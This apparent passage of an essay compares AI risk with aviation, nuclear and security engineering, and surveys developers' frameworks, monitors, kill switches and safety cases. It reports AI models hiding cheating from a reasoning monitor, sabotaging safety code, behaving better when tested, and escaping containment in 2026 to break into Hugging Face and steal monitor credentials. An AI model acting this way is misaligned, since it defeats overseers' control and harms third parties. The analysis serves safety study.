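She argues that help multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. Multiplying the odds by five does almost nothing for Mr. Topaz, but it would raise another project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent. This explains why Yudkowsky would rather give up on some projects than improve them slightly. He has since been similarly pessimistic about the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of April 1, 2022,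 ostensibly a joke, in which he announced that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem.

The curve is mathematically sound, but the million-to-one odds are a figure of speech. By the rule used earlier for airliners, supporting them with a record of past projects would take about 3 million similar projects with no successes. Coral is also wrong that everything an attacker can reach, and everything connected to it, has to be robust. Attackers who controlled one program on the seL4 helicopter still could not reach its flight controls.

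Her estimate of the extra time needed is easier to believe. She expects a secure version of a new system to take at least two years or 50 percent longer, whichever is less. One reader of the dialogue applied this to AI, arguing that if several companies are racing and some are less careful than others, one of the less careful companies will probably finish first.

### Space probes, reactors and the 2025 book

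Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that people would, by default, lose control of a superhuman AI. The book compares the problem with three kinds of engineering.

The first comparison is with space probes. Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters its atmosphere, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have met something they had not prepared it for. Nobody could fly up and repair it. AI companies also lack the precise knowledge that rocket engineers have of how their machines work.

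Nuclear reactors add the problem of speed. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come out late, mostly seconds afterwards. While a reactor needs those late neutrons to keep its chain reaction going, its power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to control it. If the reaction can grow without them, power can multiply many times within a second. The margin between slow growth and an explosion is narrow. The Chernobyl reactor crossed it in 1986, just after the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, partly because the control rods had graphite tips that briefly increased the reaction as they went in.

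The third comparison is with computer security, which Soares uses in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* to argue that alignment is close to impossible at present. He wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

The comparisons support the argument that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them. According to this argument, the alignment then has to hold under new conditions once the AI has that power, because nobody can try again if it fails.

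In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that this assumes a sharp threshold between the two periods. In the book's story, an AI "awakens" at a particular moment. If abilities grow gradually, developers will have many intermediate systems to learn from. One of Barak's readers conceded that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of seizing power might try anyway, for fear that a later AI would get there first, and that the attempt would warn people. But the same reader thought an AI with a 95 percent chance of success would still be in a situation no earlier system had faced.

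The reader has a point, because gradual change can still lead to unfamiliar conditions, such as the cold at Challenger's last launch. But gradual change also gives people the chance to stop and check for problems, which they don't have with a space probe.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating work, so they have an interest in the answer. But much of their complaint is fair, because a comparison can show that a kind of failure is possible without showing how likely it is in a different machine.

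### Average loss and worst-case loss

Researchers who train AI models measure mistakes with a number called the loss, which is higher when the output is worse. Training mostly lowers the average loss over a large set of examples. A security engineer wants to know the highest loss that somebody can cause:

- Average-case loss = the sum, over all inputs, of the probability of each input × the loss on it
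- Worst-case loss = the maximum loss over the inputs an adversary may choose

For example, suppose that two models can each receive a million different inputs, all equally likely:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 999,999 of the inputs | 0 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the last input | 100 | 0.01 |
| Average-case loss | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case loss | 100 | 0.01 |

Model A is 100 times better on average but 10,000 times worse in the worst case. A developer who compares averages will choose it, and 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the input that causes the worst case. An attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

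Model A can also perform worse without an attacker. If people start using it for a new job in which the bad input makes up 1 percent of requests, the average loss rises to 1, 10,000 times what the tests suggested. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar change, but one caused by the AI's own growing abilities.

Developers can search for bad inputs and train the model on the ones they find. But a successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

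Researchers can prove worst-case limits for a few narrow properties, such as whether tiny changes to an image can alter a small network's answer. They can't prove that a model gives no harmful advice, because nobody has defined harm precisely enough. It is often easier to limit what the model can do. If a model can only choose among four harmless replies, the worst outcome is that it gives the worst of the four, whatever anyone types.

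### Assuming the worst as a way of doing research

Some researchers use worst cases to test ideas rather than to predict the future. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described in 2021 how he does this. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to come up with a plausible story in which the AI deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the method and starts again.

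One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan that should get the best rating. In the story, the AI understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so the video looks better than anything that could really happen. Christiano didn't know whether or when an AI would do this, but the story was enough for his purposes because it contradicted nothing he knew.

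This is a much looser standard than engineers use for the worst plausible failure, but it excludes some stories. In one, an AI modelled the whole world at the level of atoms. Christiano noticed that the AI would have to simulate its own computer too, which is impossible, so he rewrote the story with a cruder model.

He gave several reasons for working this way. Thinking of a failure is often quicker than running an experiment. Simple, extreme cases are easier to reason about. A method that survives them may also work on future AI systems whose details nobody knows yet. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, and expected turning it into a working system to take far more effort than the theory.

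ARC, as the center is known, admits that its method may completely miss strategies that depend on how real models are built. Its later research has partly moved away from looking for stories. ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network from its internal numbers, using less computation than running the network on random inputs. A method like this could eventually help estimate the chance of behaviour too rare for testers to see, though it is a long way from doing that for a large language model.

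Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, thought that his colleagues were using the phrase "worst case" for several different arguments. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates them by how each would answer somebody who calls a danger far-fetched:

| Reason to assume the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | It is searching for cases like this one, so expect it to find them |
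| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The bad outcome is the usual one, so let's discuss how usual |
| You want a solution that works in any conditions | Perhaps, but a solution to the hard case also covers the easy ones |
| Your work matters most if things go badly | Agreed, but extra effort makes the most difference there |
| Many unlikely things could each cause disaster | Each is unlikely, but it is still worth preventing them all |

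The third reason is how cryptographers think. They assume that somebody reads every message, because a cipher that is secure under that assumption is also secure when there are few spies. The last reason is that small risks add up. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data. This is unlikely, but if there are 100 independent dangers with a probability of 0.5 percent each, the chance that at least one happens is about 39 percent.

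Shlegeris wrote the essay after catching himself in a mistake. If an AI is already working against its makers, ten clever reviewers will probably miss something in its plans, so blocking only some of its options achieves little. But the training procedure is not an adversary. Dangerous models that are never produced harm nobody, so if half of the models that training might produce are safe, the developer has a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one.

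### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, used the same distinction to make a broader objection. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Neural networks tolerate changes that would break other machines. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole.

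Pope's main argument is that alignment techniques, unlike security measures, have no adversary trying to defeat them. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get around it. If an alignment technique produces an AI with decent values 99 percent of the time, he sees no reason for that figure to fall. An AI that turned out badly would be an adversary, but it can't interfere with research before it exists.

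This is right about the choice of a model, and it agrees with Shlegeris. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a failure could kill millions of people, a 1 percent chance is far more than aviation or nuclear regulators would accept. Developers also train many models. If each of 100 models had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 63 percent.

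Pope accepts that users attack AI systems, but says that ChatGPT does not try to break its own rules. He expects it to be fairly easy to train models that want to avoid manipulation and will protect themselves from it. He cites answers in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disapproved of such attacks. However, a model's answers about an attack are weak evidence of how it will behave during one. An AI that pursues a goal over many days may also find that one of its own rules blocks that goal, which gives it a reason to look for exceptions.

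He also notes that no sensible parent uses the security mindset to raise a child. A decent person might do something terrible under torture, and we don't call that person evil. But one of his readers replied that people refrain from stealing mostly because society enforces the rule, and that they often treat weaker groups badly. Banks hire people of good character and still require two signatures for a large payment.

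Pope's argument is weaker when he says that most fields do not resemble computer security. Aircraft designers assume that any single part will fail because they can't trust their estimates and a mistake could kill everyone on board, even though they have no adversary in mind. Both reasons may apply to advanced AI, whether or not machine learning resembles cryptography.

His last objection is to the authority of pessimists. Experts once had good theoretical reasons to think that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and learn nothing general, and they were wrong. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of neural networks in 2008. That is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's forecasts about which methods will work, but it is weaker evidence about how much caution a working method needs.

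### Fixing problems as they appear

Many successful companies dealt with security late. PayPal's founders did not set out to fight fraud, but by 2000 it was costing the company millions of dollars a month. They wrote software that flagged suspicious patterns for human investigators, and became good enough at catching fraud to outlast many competitors. A reader of Yudkowsky's second dialogue, who had worked for a firm that advised banks on fraud, made a similar point. Banks lose some money to fraud every year and would go out of business if they lost 100 times as much. They think such a loss is unlikely, so they take moderate precautions and ignore elaborate ones.

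Yudkowsky largely agrees about cases like these. His character Coral says that if nothing important is destroyed when the software fails, fixing bugs as they show up is probably the better use of money. PayPal could count its losses, its investors could cover them, and it learned something from each fraud about the next. So the example shows that fixing problems as they appear works for losses of that size, and even then it leaves out the companies that fraud helped to ruin.

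OpenAI has made the most prominent argument for learning this way with AI, and its argument resembles Wildavsky's. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. By February 2023 it was arguing that the best approach was to release systems gradually, learn from how people used them and adjust. It said that nobody can predict every use or abuse in a laboratory, and that society needs time to adapt. In March 2025 it added that it now expected progress to be continuous, so developers would make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

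An episode a month later shows how this can work. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but the company went ahead because its formal tests and user trials had looked good. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The release exposed a fault that the formal tests and user trials had missed, but a company with more of the security mindset would probably have heeded the uneasy testers.

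OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies. Gradual release also exposes the model to attackers before the developer has learned much. Still, gradual release is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's advice, since a company can do it and also require approval before each system uses a new ability.

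### Whether anything searches for the flaw

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 clearly shows that people search for flaws in AI systems. The UK institute's tests show that AI models are also very good at searching for flaws in other people's networks.

The harder question is whether training itself can act like an adversary, which Pope denies. OpenAI researchers reported an experiment on this in March 2025. A model in training learned to pass coding tests by cheating, such as by making the program exit before the tests ran. It often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning first, so a second model monitoring that reasoning could catch it. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever the monitor caught it. After enough training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed it.

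Nobody in this experiment was trying to defeat the monitor. The training rewarded any behaviour that passed the tests without triggering the monitor, including undetected cheating. Pope's 99 percent would therefore hold for a technique that isn't part of the reward, but not necessarily for one that a model can earn reward by evading. Developers can keep some monitors out of training for this reason.

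### Whether people can survive the early failures

Gradual release requires that developers can still correct their mistakes after a failure, and so far they have been able to. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users, and it paused training in September 2026 when a research model gained limited internet access.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect weaker systems to fail in survivable ways, because their argument concerns an AI that could take control from people, and no AI yet built has been able to. The record is therefore consistent with both views, and we can infer little from it about how bad the first failure of a much stronger system would be. Models that can break into well-defended networks have raised the damage that a single failure could do.

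### Whether small failures predict large ones

If small failures in AI systems are signs of larger ones, developers can find most dangers in systems too weak to cause a disaster. Anthropic reported encouraging evidence of this link in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in more serious ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

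In the same experiment, though, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but didn't stop it from misbehaving in some longer tasks. Someone who had tested only its conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Models can also behave differently because they notice they are being tested. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply to Barnett and his colleagues, argues that current models are probably aware of being tested, and that an AI that does not believe it can escape may never try. Taken alone, this argument would make the pessimists' case impossible to refute, since good behaviour would not count as evidence against it.

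In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. The trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

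Developers could more directly test the claim that progress is continuous. Before training a new model, they could publish a list of the failures they expect, based on the current model, and later compare it with the failures they find. Accurate predictions over several generations would support OpenAI's approach. Yudkowsky's would look wiser if serious failures kept appearing that no developer had listed.

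## What AI developers do about worst-case failures

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name some of the dangerous abilities a model might gain, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if its tests find those abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that these frameworks typically set out when the company will test its models, how it will avoid underestimating their abilities, and when it will stop developing a model because the safeguards aren't ready.

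### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a High level of ability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level in computer security can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

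Aviation regulators pair each severity of harm with the highest probability they will accept. The AI thresholds have no such limit, because they are defined by what a model could do rather than how likely anyone is to be hurt. They are closer to the nuclear industry's maximum credible accident. This approach is a sensible start when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but a company can't use it to show how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

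The companies also set their own limits. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. AI companies can also rewrite their frameworks, whereas Boeing, which did much of its own checking on the 737 MAX, could not rewrite the regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

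Still, thresholds can make a company act early. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model could help people with little training make weapons, because the company could not rule it out.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, but neither law sets the thresholds.

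### The July breach and the two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

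OpenAI had missed two warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at the company noticed models reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

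OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. That model was also below the Critical level, because Astra, a later model, was the first to reach it. The framework's rule about safeguards during development therefore did not apply to the models that broke out.

On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before, and that its framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level.

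Anthropic saw no need to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its most capable models could continue as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Yet in the weeks after the July breach, both Anthropic and Meta said their own models had broken into real systems during testing.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape, on September 20, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI described its revised safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

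| Safeguard at OpenAI | Introduced | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 2023 | No comparable incident |
| First pause | August 2026 | The July breach, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved |
| Monitoring of all training and tests in which strong models use tools | August 2026 | The July breach |
| Frontier training with no internet connection | After July 2026 | The July breach |
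| Two further independent barriers to the internet | After September 20, 2026 | The second escape |
| Outside assessors on site | Agreed November 2026 | Both incidents |

The thresholds were in place before a failure, but most of the equipment and rules for enforcing them came afterward. The first pause was partly foresight, because OpenAI acted on a measurement of Astra's capabilities. But it came only weeks after the breach, and after a model from Astra's family had given itself administrator access inside OpenAI during a separate test. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but in its announcement it named the breach as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

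Monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, and its tools raised an alarm in June, but the company overruled it. NASA responded to the damaged O-rings in much the same way.

### Searching for hazards

A company can use a threshold for hacking ability to decide when to worry, but the threshold doesn't show how the harm would happen. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius observed that the companies' frameworks don't describe a structured way to search for hazards. He tried STPA, the method that examines commands, on a published plan for stopping an untrusted AI agent from leaking a company's data.

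The plan relied mostly on attack tests. A red team, people playing the attacker, would train a model to leak data as well as it could, and the company would measure how often its defences stopped the leak. Mylius instead mapped who or what controlled each part of the system, listed the commands that could be unsafe, and traced how some of them might arise. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check how much the thresholds, tests and emergency procedures cover.

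This is one analyst's demonstration on an imaginary system, so it doesn't show how many real hazards the companies have missed. The events of 2026 are better evidence for the method. For the command to stop a job, an analyst using STPA considers what happens if nobody gives the command when safety requires it, as on June 27, and what happens if it comes too late, as on September 20. A pause could also end too soon, before anyone understands what went wrong.

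Rewards in training direct a model's behavior, much as commands do. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the answer and received the reward for finishing. As with the Mars lander, every part may have worked as designed. Testing the finished model's hacking ability would not have revealed that training had rewarded this behavior.

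European law requires developers to assess serious risks, and California requires them to publish their approach. Neither law prescribes a method, so a company can comply without diagramming who can stop a job.

### Reaching the safe state

Off is a good safe state for a model in training. Developers can stop a training run, unlike an airliner in flight, and leave it stopped for weeks while they look for the fault.

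Stopping an escaped model quickly has been harder. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system noticed the September escape within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. A rule OpenAI had announced the month before required staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed.

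OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models in its research network. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a model and the end of its output. The system works whether or not researchers have built a switch into their programs. If Control Room fails, output also stops, so the system is fail-safe like the gas heater's valve.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. Staff did not decide to stop on June 27, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The 30-minute rule handles that problem better because doubt now leads to a pause. It will also stop some harmless work, so managers may be tempted to relax it.

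Turning a model off may be less safe after release, because a sudden stop could hurt people if hospitals or power companies depend on it. These organizations need a plan for working without the model, much as the British hospitals needed a standby network in 2017. No law in force in the United States requires developers to have a kill switch. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

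### Layers that fail together

OpenAI's November plan has four layers of defence:

- training that makes the model behave as intended
- barriers that limit what it can reach
- filters that block dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, with staff who can intervene

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on barriers and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Safety then depends less on the barriers and more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI therefore tests that behaviour before it lets the model out of isolation, but it has to rely on those tests much more than it did a day earlier.

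Suppose that each of the four layers fails once in 100 attempts by a model to do something harmful:

- All four fail, if independent: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million
- All four fail, if a tenth of each layer's failures have one common cause: about 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000

Nobody knows the true figures, but the events of July showed that a common cause is plausible. The models that got through OpenAI's barriers also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alarm. A single breach could therefore defeat both the barriers and the monitoring.

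OpenAI has since tried to separate the layers, and it says a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. This resembles aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. OpenAI keeps testing whether the separation works by attacking its own barriers with teams of its strongest models.

The company also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This lets defences improve as models become more dangerous, but models trained in similar ways may have the same blind spots. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers worked separately, yet some of their programs failed on the same inputs. Defending with models from a different developer might help, but someone would have to measure how often both developers' models miss the same things.

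Layers of protection also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. European law requires developers to secure their most powerful models and the computers that run them, but it doesn't set a minimum number of layers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It makes someone explain why all the layers and tests add up to enough protection. For a training run, the main parts might look like this:

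| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not reach the internet |
| Scope | This model, on these computers, until the run ends |
| Argument | It would have to pass three barriers, and no single fault opens more than one |
| Evidence | Attacks on each barrier, checks for shared parts and timed practice stops |

A reviewer can challenge any row. For example, the barriers might share an administrator's password, or the red team might have tested a weaker model. If the developer later connects the computers to a new service, the scope is no longer accurate and the argument needs to be reviewed again.

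*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI moved partway towards this on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents.

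OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". This is fair, because a safety case is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of good practices is not yet such an argument. The company has begun to write safety-case documents and will show some to outside assessors, but it does not have to satisfy a regulator before it trains a model.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems, worried that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and say too little about how much risk is tolerable. An assurance case for a chatbot could leave out the people who act on its answers. They also pointed out that developers lack theories for predicting a model's behaviour. An aircraft engineer who tests a wing at some loads can use physics to predict how it will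 behave at others, but a developer who tests a model on 10,000 prompts has much less reason to be confident about the next one.

Bloomfield and Rushby added that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that using more of the everyday methods doesn't make them rigorous enough. OpenAI would not have discovered that its training was rewarding break-ins by running ten times as many ordinary tests.

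*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases written by alignment researchers have serious limitations by the standards of established safety engineering. It reworks one such case, on deceptive models and dangerous weapons, to show what that engineering can add. Because the paper calls for better safety cases, it supports OpenAI's goal, but it also makes the present guidelines look rather thin.

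A company can also complete a safety case without looking hard for failures. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although its makers and the air force had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and rested on the belief that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. An AI company that writes a safety case for a model it has already decided to train is also tempted to assume that the model is safe.

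No law in California or the EU requires a full safety case. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest, requiring developers to explain in a report why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable.

### 86 percent and one in a billion

A safety case for a model's behaviour would need evidence that the model is reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested how reliably 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. When the researchers counted a question as correct only if a model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, their average fell to 86 percent.

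The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a special weakness. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get five tries in a row right about 86 percent of the time. But a long job needs every step to be right, and the usual single-try score doesn't show how quickly small error rates add up.

The 86 percent figure and aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that models are millions of times too unreliable. The exam counts wrong answers, most of which would hurt nobody, and the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The aviation limit covers catastrophic failures that happen despite a system's backups and warnings. Individual aircraft parts fail far more often.

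The comparison is still useful for deciding where to put a model in a design. A part that answers easy questions inconsistently can be one of several checks, but it should not be the only safeguard that keeps a mistake from becoming a disaster. Even if the models improved, an exam of this size could not show that one was reliable enough for that role. By the rule used earlier for failure rates, a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate was below about 1 in 180.

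### Outside inspectors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether anyone would notice.

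The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

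The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are stricter about publication. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. A model of that kind did most of the damage in July. If Transluce finds another like it, the board's safety committee will learn of it, but the public may not, including the next company in Hugging Face's position.

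In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Apollo and Transluce may at least say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers will know which conclusions to treat with suspicion.

METR's review of Anthropic, published on November 5, shows what outsiders can add. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors speed up. Five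 days later, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

These conditions would be unusual in aviation. The NTSB doesn't need Boeing's permission to examine a wreck, and Boeing can't choose which NTSB staff do it. The FAA can also ground an airplane, whereas an assessor who finds a dangerous model can only complain, first to OpenAI's managers and then to the board's committee. California's act requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. OpenAI has backed two California bills on independent assessment and AI auditors, and wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules.

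### Reporting incidents

OpenAI's new policy is to investigate every failure of a safeguard, whether or not it hurt anyone, and to publish its findings where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. This is more than most software companies do, but unlike in NASA's reporting system for pilots, the company itself decides which cases outsiders read about.

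The legal duties do not clearly cover the July breach. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most of the act's definitions of such an incident involve actual injury, death or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

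Europe's AI Act requires prompt reports of serious incidents, but according to The Next Web, that duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the July incident never went on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its European and Californian procedures to internal models only in some cases.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the models did. Full public records might help attackers, so a regulator that could read everything and publish the lessons would probably be safer. For now, the pressure to disclose comes from prosecutors. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Prosecutors can uncover a great deal, but the threat of punishment discourages people from reporting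 their mistakes.

### Self-driving cars

Companies that put AI in cars already face stricter rules. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required them to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under its current order, they must report a crash within five days if it kills someone or sends someone to hospital. The regulator publishes the data, so outsiders can study the crashes.

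Safety cases are also further along for driverless cars. A voluntary standard for them, UL 4600, appeared in 2020, and in 2023 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a description of how it builds its safety cases. Waymo can also draw on its driving record as evidence. A study by Waymo staff (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) found that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

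Even this record has limits. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the same 3 ÷ n rule that applies to aircraft. People at least agree on what counts as a mile or a death, but developers of general-purpose models, which do thousands of different jobs, have no comparable unit of use.

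A crash involving a Cruise taxi showed why it is hard to choose a safe state and why a duty to report is valuable. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which is normally safe after a crash, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company $1.5 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the taxi business in 2024.

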